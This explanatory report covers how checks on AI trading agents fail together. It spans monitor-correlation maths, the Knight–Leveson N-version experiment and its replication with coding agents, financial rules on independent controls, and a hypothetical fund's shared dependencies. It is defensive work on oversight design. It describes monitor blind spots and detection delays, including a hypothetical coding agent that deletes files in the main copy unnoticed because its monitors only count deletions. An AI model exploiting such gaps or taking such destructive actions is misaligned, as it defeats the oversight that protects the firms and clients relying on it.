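A different model may correctly read a company's announcement that it has "cut its loss forecast", which the trader in the earlier example mistakes for bad news. Lu and Song's results suggest that a different model is worth trying as the reviewer if it is capable enough, but the firm should measure the benefit rather than assume it because the models come from different suppliers. Using a different reviewer inside one firm also does little to stop many firms from selling at the same time. In Kohli's simulation of AI wealth managers,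 spreading clients across more AI providers barely changed the worst market falls the agents caused.

Different information means giving the reviewer the original announcement, the customer's instruction and the broker's record of positions, so that it doesn't have to rely on the trader's summary. In the Apple case, a reviewer that fetched the sentiment counts and a longer price history could have questioned both weak figures, even if it was the same model as the analysts. But a second copy of the trader's model may still misread the announcement. Starting a new session is not enough either, since the model in Song's experiment did not review its own work significantly better in a new session than in the one where it had written it.

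A different kind of check could compare the old and new loss forecasts as numbers. If the expected loss has fallen from $50 million to $30 million, arithmetic shows that the news is good, regardless of how a model reads the sentence. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most with mathematical and logical problems and less with factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. Firms may therefore benefit from turning part of a judgement into a calculation.

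For the customer who wants less exposure to chip makers, a program could add up her chip shares before and after the proposed order and block any order that raises the total. It would need a list of chip makers and the broker's record of her holdings. Somebody must also turn her request into the rule that the total should fall. If the trading model writes this rule and has misunderstood her, the program will enforce the wrong rule, so she should confirm it before the agent starts trading.

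## How much protection additional checks provide

A firm that cannot make its checks fully independent might add more of them instead. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) works out mathematically how much that can help. Nagaraj and Lee are Federal Reserve economists, but they write in their own names and call the paper preliminary. Their fourth chapter models a group of monitors that take readings of an AI agent at intervals while it runs, then combine those readings.

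### Why five monitors can be worth two

Suppose several monitors estimate the same quantity, such as a fund's exposure, and the firm averages their estimates. Each estimate has an error with variance s², and the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of r. (The failure correlation, ρ, is a different measure. It compares which events two checks miss, whereas r compares the errors in their readings.)

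The variance of the sum of N errors is N times s², plus r times s² for each of the N(N − 1) ways to pair one monitor with another. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = s²(r + (1 − r)/N)

Adding monitors shrinks the second term but not the first, which comes from the error that all the monitors share. The variance therefore never falls below r times s². N independent monitors would have a variance of s²/N, so N correlated monitors reduce the variance as much as N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones.

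| Correlation between errors | 2 monitors are worth | 5 are worth | 20 are worth | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.4, a firm with five monitors would do slightly better with two independent ones. Going from five monitors to 20 adds the equivalent of less than half an independent monitor. Ross and colleagues used the formula behind these figures for the part of trading agents' orders that averaging cannot remove. Begin and colleagues calculated that ten copies of one model are equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters, and the formula gives the same result.

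In Nagaraj and Lee's trading example, the monitors include a risk engine, an order-flow monitor and a profit-and-loss monitor. If they all use the same market feed, one false price can cause errors in all of them, and the correlation between their errors approaches 1. Adding another monitor on that feed then provides almost no extra protection. Nagaraj and Lee recommend monitors that observe different things, as Citigroup's risk system did when it calculated exposure from actual positions.

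Taking the median of the readings instead of the average protects against a single broken monitor, such as one that reads a missing price as −1. The median holds up as long as fewer than half the readings are wrong, but its variance is about 57% higher than the average's when every monitor works and their errors are independent. If the shared feed sends −1 to all the monitors, the median is also −1.

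### Checks that block orders by themselves

Many trading controls can each block an order on their own, without averaging their results with those of other checks. A size limit, for example, can block an order that every other check would pass, so the figures in the table do not translate directly into missed orders.

Suppose two monitors each miss 1% of bad orders because their readings come out too low. If their errors follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.4, both monitors miss about 9 bad orders in 10,000, compared with 1 if they were independent. The correlation between their failures is only about 0.08, and adding the second monitor still cuts the misses from 100 to 9. A correlation of 0.4 between errors is therefore much less damaging here than a correlation of 0.4 between failures would be.

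Each new check also blocks some sound orders that the others would have allowed. The bell curve describes outages poorly, because when a shared feed freezes, every monitor that uses it can have the same large error at once.

### Quantities that no monitor reads

Correlated errors make a signal harder to detect, but in a blind spot there is no signal. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of an AI coding agent whose monitors all count its destructive operations, such as deletions, but none checks their targets. If the agent switches from deleting files in a scratch copy to deleting them in the main copy, the count stays the same. Adding more counters or making them faster or more accurate would not help, but adding one monitor that checks the targets would.

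A trading agent could similarly sell $10 million of heavily traded shares and buy $10 million of shares that hardly trade. Monitors that track only the value of its holdings would show no change, even though the fund could not sell the new shares quickly. Knight Capital's upstream checks also had a gap, since none of them covered the orders its router sent out.

Some problems affect a monitored quantity only later. The thinly traded shares, for instance, might swing more in price and eventually set off a loss alert. Nagaraj and Lee point out that another control can hide this delayed signal. If the firm automatically hedges the agent's losses, the loss alert may not go off while the agent carries on.

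They therefore recommend monitoring what an agent attempts as well as the result. Suppose a gateway rejects 50 oversized orders from one agent in a morning. The agent's position stays within its limit, so a position monitor gives no warning, but a log of draft orders would reveal the problem.

### Detecting a drift in time

A monitor that reads the right quantity can still be too slow. In Nagaraj and Lee's numerical example, a trading agent's leverage starts 2 units below its limit and rises by 0.1 a second, so it reaches the limit in 20 seconds. The monitors check every 0.1 seconds. Their readings are noisy, so they need about 35 checks to distinguish a real drift from chance. The average delay before detection is

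delay = checking interval × (½ + ln(1/α) / D)

where α is the false-alarm level, here 0.001, and D is the amount of information in each check, here 0.2. The ½ is there because the drift starts, on average, halfway between two checks. The delay comes to 3.5 seconds, and the system takes another 0.05 seconds to react. By then the agent has covered less than a fifth of the distance to its limit.

If the monitors check every 30 seconds, the agent can reach the limit before the first check. The formula gives an average delay of about 17 minutes. To finish in time on average, the monitors would have to check at least once every 0.57 seconds.

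More accurate readings would loosen this requirement. A monitor with exact leverage readings could act on a single check. If it checked every 30 seconds, it would still act too late about a third of the time, depending on when the drift began.

Correlated errors also slow detection. If the 0.2 in the example describes one monitor, five independent monitors would detect the drift in about 0.7 seconds. Five monitors with an error correlation of 0.4 would take about 1.8 seconds, and adding more could not reduce the time below 1.4 seconds.

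These calculations treat each check as new evidence. When a price feed has frozen, the 35th check only repeats the first, so checking more often does not help. Staggering five monitors that each check every 30 seconds reduces the longest gap between checks from 30 seconds to six, but it does not remove a persistent error that they all share.

Nagaraj and Lee count any breach of the limit as a failure, which can make late detection look worthless. Knight Capital's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. A monitor that took 3.5 seconds to stop the router would have let them exceed the $2 million limit, but it would have held them to roughly $9 million instead of $6.65 billion.

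### Trades that cannot be undone

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring, however fast, cannot lower the chance of a disaster when trades are irreversible. Only prevention can, by which they mean a control set up in advance that makes the agent unable to take the dangerous action. Their example is a hard limit at the gateway through which orders leave the firm.

One assumption carries this conclusion. They assume that the irreversible act takes no time, and that how often it occurs depends only on which actions are available to the agent. Nothing that monitors or operators do while the agent is running can change that rate. If such acts occur at an average rate of Λ, the chance of at least one during a period T is

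1 − e^(−ΛT)

If disasters happen once a week on average, the chance of at least one on any given day is about 13%, whether the firm has one monitor or a thousand. Nagaraj and Lee got the same result in simulations, but it was guaranteed because they set the timing of the disasters independently of the monitors.

The assumption suits a single huge order that arrives without warning. The argument for it is that a halt helps only if it comes before the act, and monitors detect an instantaneous act only when it happens. But many disasters build up gradually. Monitors that notice a few strange orders can halt the agent before it sends a ruinous one. Knight Capital's error produced four million trades, and a halt could have prevented most of them, though it could not have reversed the first.

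Nagaraj and Lee accept that monitoring regains some value if the act takes time, such as when an order needs confirmation or waits before it becomes final. They classify building in such a delay as prevention, which is fair because it has to be done in advance. But the delay only helps if a person or program then notices the problem. At Citigroup, the execution algorithm spread the sales over the day, and the trader used that time to cancel most of them.

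Real preventive limits can also fail along with the monitors. In the model, prevention removes the dangerous action, but a real dollar limit may rely on the same price feed as the monitors. A limit on Citigroup's basket might have done so.

The argument still supports applying hard limits before a trade, because they are the only checks discussed here that can stop the first bad order. Monitoring can stop the orders that follow, so the argument does not justify spending less on it.

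### Twenty-seven programs for the same problem

The formulas treat the correlation between errors as an input and do not explain why checks built by different people would have correlated errors. Software engineers faced this question in the 1980s. Some hoped to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the versions' outputs are put to a majority vote. The expected gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently.

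In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

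Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Programs from different universities also failed together. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times, a failure correlation of about 0.22.

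Some of the students had made the same mistake. A program can decide whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do, but these students checked for only one of these angles. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, because the rest of their code differed. Whenever the second program failed for this reason, so did the first. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for the mistake, because earlier researchers had already used that specification and exposed its ambiguities.

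### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that Knight and Leveson had studied a casual classroom exercise with a small problem, too little testing and no proper development method. They believed a more disciplined process would have removed most of the shared faults.

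*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes and answers these objections. The students had tested their own programs before the 200 admission tests. Their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, although the reply concedes that the UCLA inputs may have been chosen to be hard. Both sides used students and small programs. The later UCLA study that the critics cited counted faults but did not test statistically whether the programs failed independently.

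Mark Joseph, one of the critics, argued that a group of programs gives a wrong answer only if most of them make the same error, and that Knight and Leveson had also counted cases where the programs failed in different ways. They replied that a system that gives no answer has failed too. That is true of an aircraft's controls, but a trading firm can often treat disagreement as a reason to block the order, so Joseph's distinction matters more for trading than it did for missiles. However, it made no difference to Knight and Leveson's own data. The outcome was identical when they repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 yes-or-no results that a program produced.

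The strongest evidence for Knight and Leveson's finding came from a later study led by NASA, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Four universities produced 20 programs for it, and one of the pair's critics, John Kelly, was among the researchers. According to Knight and Leveson, these programs did not fail independently either. They had claimed only that this was true of their own programs and that predictions assuming independence might be too optimistic, not that N-version programming was useless.

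### Some cases are harder for everyone

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed mathematically that programs can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers never communicate, because some inputs are harder to handle than others.

Let θ be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on a given input. A program picked at random fails with a probability equal to the average of θ over all inputs. Two programs picked separately both fail on that input with probability θ², so their overall chance of failing together is the average of θ². The average of a square exceeds the square of the average by the variance:

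P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The programs fail independently only if the variance is zero, meaning every input is equally hard. In the earlier example of calm and turbulent days, both checks missed 3.25 bad orders in 10,000. If they had failed independently, both would have missed 1 in 10,000, and the variance accounts for the other 2.25.

Using separate teams, suppliers and offices prevents copying and shared instructions, but it does not make hard cases easier. An ambiguous company announcement may be hard for most language models to interpret, and a missing price may be hard for most risk programs to handle.

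Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many more programs can be needed when some inputs are harder than others. In an example where the average program fails twice in 10,000 runs, a majority vote of five independent programs would fail less than once in a billion runs. With a plausible spread of difficulty across inputs, matching that rate takes 17 programs. If there are inputs on which more than half of all programmers would fail, adding programs cannot bring the failure rate to zero.

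When most programs fail on an input, adding voters makes a majority vote more likely to be wrong. If 60% of programs fail on the input, a single program chosen at random has a 60% chance of being wrong, and a majority of three has about a 65% chance. A firm that let three AI reviewers decide by majority could have this problem. It could avoid the problem by letting any one reviewer block an order. Adding a reviewer could then never cause the firm to miss a bad order, though it could cause more false alarms.

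### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. They used combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the admission tests.

| | Students, 1986 | AI coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
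| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program, per million tests | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Joint failures expected if independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |

The AI programs were mostly better than the students', but they still failed together almost four times as often as independent programs would. Using different tools did not solve the problem. Among pairs in which both programs had failures, 55% of pairs from different tools (87 of 158) failed on exactly the same tests, compared with 65% of pairs from the same tool (34 of 52).

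Many of the programs made the same geometry mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

Redundancy still helped when Ron and colleagues took a majority vote within every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million tests, largely because the vote could overrule the worst program, which accounted for over half of all failures. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because at least two of their members failed on the same tests. Voting therefore protected well against one unusually bad program, but much less against mistakes that several programs shared.

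The experiment used one programming problem with an exact answer, and the researchers ran each combination only once, so the failure rates are weak evidence about trading. The experiment does show that using different AI tools and models is not enough to make programs fail independently.

### No figures yet for real trading

Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative and their model as a deliberate caricature. The model reduces an agent's risk to two or three quantities whose random movements follow a bell curve, but real markets have far more extreme moves. Their simulations mostly match their formulas, which shows that the algebra is sound but doesn't show that the model describes a trading desk. They leave open how strongly the errors of real monitors are correlated, how quickly a failing agent reaches its limits and how many monitors depend on the same data.

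How often checks fail together is hard to measure because joint failures are rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independent failures at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs. Trading checks fail more often, so their joint failures are easier to measure, but this still takes a lot of data. To tell whether two checks both miss 1 in 10,000 bad orders or 2 in 10,000, a firm might need about 100,000 bad orders, which would produce roughly 10 joint misses at the lower rate and 20 at the higher.

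A firm could generate that many test orders by computer, but the orders would contain only the kinds of error the testers had thought of. Knight and Leveson cite a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. They suggest that people who write tests may overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

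## What financial rules mean by an independent check

Few trading firms are likely to measure how often their checks fail together unless somebody makes them. Financial rules already call for "independent" or "separate" checks in several places, but the words can mean four different things:

- **Separate staff:** the person who monitors a trader does not work for that trader.
- **Separate control:** the trader cannot change the limits.
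- **Separate systems:** each check has its own software and data.
- **Separate failures:** the checks miss the same bad order no more often than chance would predict.

Only separate failures amount to independence in the statistical sense. The other three may help to produce it.

### The US market access rule

SEC Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. A broker must reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. It must also reject apparent duplicates and orders with an unreasonable price or size, judged one at a time or over a short period.

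The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It may hand certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the end customer better, but it may not hand over the financial limits. A trading firm therefore cannot raise its broker's limit.

However, exclusive control does not guarantee separate data, because a broker and its customer can both take prices from the same feed. It also does not protect against faults inside the broker, such as the one at Knight Capital.

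The broker must review the "overall effectiveness" of its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. A thorough review could look for checks that fail together, but the rule does not require this. FINRA's *Market Access* lists protecting "the stability of the financial system" among the rule's aims, but each broker reviews only its own controls.

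The rule covers orders from AI agents because the limits apply no matter who or what chose the trade. But the financial limits check credit, price, size and duplication, not whether the order matches what the customer asked for. They may also have little effect when hundreds of agents sell at once, because customers who sell shares they already own use no credit.

The SEC proposed changes to the rule in June 2026. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) describes them as conforming amendments, needed because the rule refers to another rule that the SEC wants to repeal. Such amendments would leave the broker's limits and its control over them in place.

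### The EU and UK rules on algorithmic trading

The EU's main standard is RTS 6, formally the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, UK trading firms must follow that version and MAR 7A, a chapter of the FCA's handbook. In July 2026 the FCA proposed moving or revoking several related standards, but A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* does not list RTS 6 among them.

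RTS 6 requires price collars, limits on the value and volume of orders, and a cap on messages to the exchange. It also requires a limit on how many times a strategy can run before a member of staff must switch it back on. A firm must be able to cancel all its open orders immediately. The standard does not require this kill function to have its own connection to the exchange, so it could depend on the same system as a faulty algorithm.

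The standard is most explicit about separating staff. A firm must keep its trading desks apart from risk control and compliance "to ensure that unauthorised trading activity cannot be concealed". This protects against deliberate wrongdoing, but the Citigroup trader made an honest mistake.

Both the trader and an independent risk function must monitor trading live. The risk function counts as independent if it does not report to the trader and can challenge the trader's decisions. ESMA adds in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that the head of a trading desk is not independent of the desk's traders, and that an IT department lacks the powers to challenge a trader.

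A trader and a risk officer may report to different managers but ask the same language model whether an alert matters. They can still meet this definition of independence, because it covers reporting lines and powers, not the tools they use. If the model misreads the alert, both may ignore it.

RTS 6 comes closer to requiring separate systems when a client sends orders to an exchange under a broker's trading code, an arrangement called direct electronic access. The broker's controls must then be "separate and distinct" from the client's, and only the broker may set the limits its controls apply. But the broker and the client may both use controls from an outside supplier, so they could be running copies of the same program, with different limits but the same bug.

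Firms must compare their trading records with those of exchanges, brokers and clearing houses, in real time if those records are supplied in real time. This requirement is less prominent, but it does more to give checks a separate source of information. If an order router loses count of its trades, as Knight's did, the exchange's record should still be right. The comparison would not have caught Citigroup's mistake before the selling began, because the firm's records and the exchange's would have agreed on what it had sold.

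### How close RTS 6 comes to testing joint failure

Two of the yearly tests in RTS 6 could reveal checks that fail together. In one, a firm must show that its trading systems and controls can withstand twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months. A test like this might have exposed the problem with Knight's risk monitor, which fell behind when volume rose. But a firm whose busiest day had 10 million messages only has to test with 20 million, and a runaway algorithm could send more.

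The other test covers the firm's plans for disruptions, which must include scenarios such as the loss of systems, staff, suppliers or data centres, and the "loss or alteration of critical data". A firm could use this test to look for a common cause of failure by switching off a price feed and seeing which checks stop working. However, the requirement is mainly about keeping the business running or shutting it down safely, so a firm might test only whether trading can move to a backup site.

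ESMA's briefing draws on a 2024 review of pre-trade controls across the EU, which followed the 2022 flash crash in Nordic shares. Some of its advice would make controls more independent. For example, ESMA advises firms not to rely solely on the exchange's checks. It also advises them to limit both the original order and the smaller orders cut from it, and to check that the smaller orders do not total more than the original.

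Other advice may lead firms to drop controls that look redundant but would be needed if another control failed. ESMA lets a firm leave out a type of control if another already achieves the same goal, provided the firm explains why in its yearly assessment. Citigroup used similar reasoning in 2021 when it switched off some of its router's checks.

ESMA also suggests writing hard limits into the trading algorithm's code where possible, so that it cannot produce an order above them. These limits work fast and are difficult for a trader to bypass, but one bug can affect both the limit and the algorithm because they are in the same program. A second limit outside the algorithm would reduce this risk.

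ESMA expects firms to record how often each control triggers. Firms can use these counts to spot a limit that is too loose or too strict, but not to detect joint failures, because each control's count is the same whether two controls miss the same orders or different ones.

The FCA's 2025 review of ten trading firms assessed compliance with the UK version of RTS 6. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* reports that the review found gaps in governance, testing, deployment and market-abuse surveillance.

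### US guidance on checking models

Banks use models to price assets, estimate risk and set limits. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, recommending that banks have each model validated by people with no role in developing or using it and no stake in its approval. The regulators also told banks to consider whether shared data or assumptions could make several models go wrong at once. This is close to the idea of a common cause, though the regulators did not ask banks to measure a failure correlation.

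On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the agencies, said the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", according to RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). Regulators can still criticise a bank if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law, as KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains.

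The new guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It therefore covers a machine-learning model that forecasts trading volume but not a language-model agent that chooses what to buy. KPMG reports that the agencies planned to ask for information on AI models, including the excluded kinds. If such an agent trades through a US broker, the market access rule still applies to its orders.

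### Four kinds of independence compared

| Rule or guidance | Separate staff | Separate control | Separate systems | Separate failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Not specified | Required: the broker controls its own limits | Not required | Yearly review, with no count of joint failures |
| RTS 6 (EU and UK) | Required for live monitoring | Required for a broker whose clients trade under its code | Partly: distinct controls for such clients, and comparison with outside records | Partly: yearly tests of high volume and disruptions |
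| US bank guidance, 2011 (replaced) | Recommended for validation | Not covered | Not covered | Recommended that banks consider shared data and assumptions |
| US bank guidance, 2026 | Nothing enforceable | Nothing enforceable | Nothing enforceable | Nothing enforceable |

The table only partly supports the claim that financial rules secure separate staff and control but seldom require firms to measure joint failure. None of these rules requires a firm to report how often two checks miss the same order, but they are less consistent on staff and control than the claim suggests. The US market access rule is strict about control but does not specify separate staff for live monitoring. RTS 6 is strict about staff, but only brokers that give clients direct access must have exclusive control.

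Separate staff and separate control are still worth having. A trader under pressure cannot loosen a limit that somebody else controls, and a risk officer who does not report to the trader can object more freely. Both arrangements remove a shared incentive, which is a source of dependence, but they do not remove dependence on a shared price feed.

### When many firms use the same supplier

Under RTS 6, a trading firm remains fully responsible for software it buys. ESMA adds that a firm should be able to suspend outsourced algorithmic trading without the supplier's consent or help. For an AI agent, this means the firm's stop button should still work when the AI company's service is down.

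Contracts like this protect one firm at a time. If five firms depend on one AI supplier, each can have a good contract and a working stop button, but all five may still have to stop trading in the same minute.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect in January 2025, addresses this problem more directly. Financial firms must keep a register of their technology contracts. Before signing a contract for an important function, they must consider whether they would depend too heavily on one supplier. European regulators can also designate a supplier as critical and oversee it themselves.

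Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It also included Bloomberg and the data business of the London Stock Exchange Group, so DORA oversight covers suppliers of market data. The list had no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, although the cloud companies on it sell access to AI models.

The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties". Its rules took effect in January 2025, and the Treasury decides which suppliers to designate. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any, and urged it to include major AI and cloud suppliers.

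Both regimes aim mainly to make important suppliers more reliable, which reduces the risk that an outage disables many firms' checks at once. They do much less to prevent those checks from misreading something in the same way, because an AI service that never goes down can still give every customer the same wrong answer.

Regulation can even increase dependence on a few suppliers. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, a post on the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) blog, Adrian (2026) warns against policies that favour a small set of approved AI providers. An approved supplier may well be safer for each firm that uses it, but if every firm switches to that supplier, the market loses whatever protection it had from firms using different suppliers.

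### What authorities know about similar models

Several official bodies have warned that AI could make firms act alike. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that firms relying on similar models might take similar positions and react the same way under stress. That December, scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, listed uniform models and reliance on a few suppliers among their concerns.

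Adrian suggests that future flash crashes may come less from coding errors than from many AI systems reacting to the same information. He says some AI-based funds already rebalance much faster than traditional ones, which can amplify price swings when their models respond to similar signals.

FMSB is less concerned than Adrian. It considers the potential for systemic risk from AI in trading limited for now because people still supervise the systems. They may differ partly because FMSB looked only at wholesale trading, while Adrian also covers investment funds, lending and financial infrastructure.

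The authorities lack the data to settle the matter. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across major economies, reported that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI and had gaps in their data. Adrian calls for better information on who uses AI, which models and suppliers they depend on, and what assets they hold. A regulator needs all three, because funds with different AI models can still hold the same shares.

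Adrian also wants stress tests that capture how quickly AI systems act and how they affect one another. The Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests. The volume test in RTS 6 can't replace these tests because each firm runs it alone, away from the live market. It shows whether a firm's systems can handle a high volume of orders, but not what happens to prices when other firms sell too.

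Regulators have begun to use AI for supervision as well. Adrian notes that relying too heavily on AI output could create blind spots during a crisis. If a supervisor used the same language model as the firms it oversees, it could miss the same warning signs.

### Firms that pass their audits and markets that do not

Even a perfect audit of every firm could miss a danger that comes from their combined trading. Suppose each of ten funds trades $1 million of the same share, and each $1 million of net buying or selling moves the price by 0.1%. If one fund sells alone, the price falls 0.1%, which costs the fund $1,000. An auditor would probably consider that harmless.

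If all ten funds sell together, the price moves 1% and each fund loses $10,000, for a total of $100,000. Together, the ten funds lose 100 times as much as one fund selling alone, because each pays for the price movement that all ten caused.

Real funds do not always trade the same way. If each fund is equally likely to buy or sell, and the correlation between any two funds' orders is r, the average combined cost for N funds is

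combined cost = cost for one fund × N × (1 + (N − 1)r)

| Correlation between the funds' orders | Average combined cost for ten funds |
|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 |
| 0.4 | $46,000 |
| 1 | $100,000 |

An auditor who examined each fund separately and added up the results would get $10,000 in every case. The auditor would be missing r, which no single fund's records contain.

Aldridge (2026), in *Liquidity-Based Audit of AI and Algorithmic Trading Strategies*, derives a similar result in a fuller model, where the loss from correlated strategies grows with the square of their number. She also proposes an audit that measures whether a strategy's position tends to rise and fall with prices, without needing access to its code. Buying as prices rise uses up other traders' offers, while buying as prices fall gives sellers someone to trade with.

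This could suit AI, because an auditor could classify an agent from its trades and market prices without interpreting its reasoning. A regulator could add up the results from many firms to see whether too many were likely to need buyers at the same time.

But the classification depends on the market as well as the strategy. Aldridge shows this with a rule that buys a share after its price has risen. When price moves tend to reverse the next day, the rule supplies liquidity, meaning that it makes trading easier for others. When price moves tend to continue, the same rule uses liquidity up. In her data on US shares, daily moves tended to reverse in every year from 2016 to 2025. A fund using this rule could therefore supply liquidity for a decade and then start using it up once prices began to trend, even if its code stayed the same.

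Her measure of trading costs is also rough. The spread it implies (the gap between buying and selling prices) explained only about 14% of the variation in the spreads traders quoted. This is a reason to be cautious about using the audit to set limits, but it does not weaken the basic argument about combined trading.

In one of FMSB's hypothetical cases, two dealers each use a self-learning AI agent to trade corporate bonds. The agents respond to the same signals and may withdraw their offers together, which would make prices jump. FMSB says that any highly automated system can behave like this, and that firms already address it when they validate, monitor and test their models. Older systems do carry a similar risk, but neither dealer can see the other's agent, so neither can validate how the two behave together.

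### Do AI systems need their own rules?

FMSB argues for keeping rules that apply to any technology. The line between AI and older statistical methods is blurred, and a legal definition of AI could soon be out of date. A firm can also test a model's output even when nobody can explain how the model produced it. Above all, a limit outside the AI works the same way whether the order comes from a person, a simple program or a language model.

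European law already takes much of this approach. RTS 6 does not mention AI, but ESMA treats any program that determines an order's timing, price or quantity as algorithmic trading, even if a person must approve the order. The EU's AI Act does not currently class algorithmic trading as high-risk, though EU authorities review the high-risk list every year. ESMA also recommends retesting a system after a firm retrains its machine-learning parts or replaces a data feed.

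This is a strong case for keeping the existing limits, but it gives less support for assuming they are enough. In February 2026, FMSB cited SR 11-7 as guidance that applied equally to AI and traditional models. Two months later, US regulators replaced it with guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI. FMSB accepts that its conclusion would change if AI became fully autonomous or entered the control layer. It also says that independent controls become more important as AI systems gain autonomy.

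*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that new rules are needed. Financial regulation holds a firm responsible because the firm is supposed to understand and control its risks. With an AI agent, the company that trained the model or the one that adapted it may hold much of that knowledge. Some risks appear only when these companies' products interact, so perhaps no company in the chain knows about them in advance.

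Reed and colleagues would therefore extend regulation to AI suppliers, while keeping the trading firm primarily responsible. They also consider supervision after the event ineffective for autonomous AI. Microsoft, which sells AI services, funded the research, though it seems unlikely to benefit from closer regulation of suppliers.

Their argument is most convincing for information that a firm cannot get for itself. A trading firm can test its own price collar, but it cannot easily find out whether its trading and reviewing models were trained on the same data, or how many competitors use them. A supplier may know both. DORA and the UK regime let regulators question suppliers they designate as critical, but a smaller AI company could fall outside both.

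A requirement to test for joint failure, by contrast, would not need to mention AI. Citigroup's missing price weakened two conventional checks, and two language models that misread the same announcement cause the same kind of problem. One rule could cover both cases by requiring firms to identify anything that more than one check relies on and to test what happens when it fails. The rule would still apply if firms replaced today's language models with something else.

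## Designing and testing checks that fail separately

A firm can look for dependencies that its checks share before a rule requires it. Suppose a fund lets one AI agent trade US shares. The agent uses a language model, Model A, to read news and choose trades, and it gets prices from a data service, Feed 1. The fund has five checks on the agent: an AI reviewer that also runs on Model A, a price collar, a position limit, a loss alert and a kill switch. Most of this hypothetical fund's weaknesses have appeared in real incidents.

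### What the five checks share

In the table, bold marks anything that two or more of the checks depend on.

| | AI reviewer | Price collar | Position limit | Loss alert | Kill switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price source | **Feed 1** | **Feed 1** | **Feed 1** | **Feed 1** | None |
| Record of trades | **Agent's log** | None | **Agent's log** | **Agent's log** | None |
| AI model | **Model A** | None | None | **Model A** | None |
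| Software | **Agent's server** | **Agent's server** | **Agent's server** | **Agent's server** | **Agent's server** |
| Supplier | **AI company** | **In-house** | **In-house** | **AI company** | **In-house** |
| Staff who can change it | **Trading desk** | **Trading desk** | **Trading desk** | **Trading desk** | **Trading desk** |
| Threshold | Desk's written instructions | **Last year's volatility** | **Last year's volatility** | **Last year's volatility** | Supervisor's judgement |
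| Power to act | **Server drops the order** | **Server drops the order** | **Server drops the order** | **Supervisor must act** | **Supervisor must act** |

The checks share 32 of the 40 entries. Even the loss alert depends on Model A, which writes a summary of each alert for the supervisor. A single fault on the agent's server could disable all five checks and leave the agent running.

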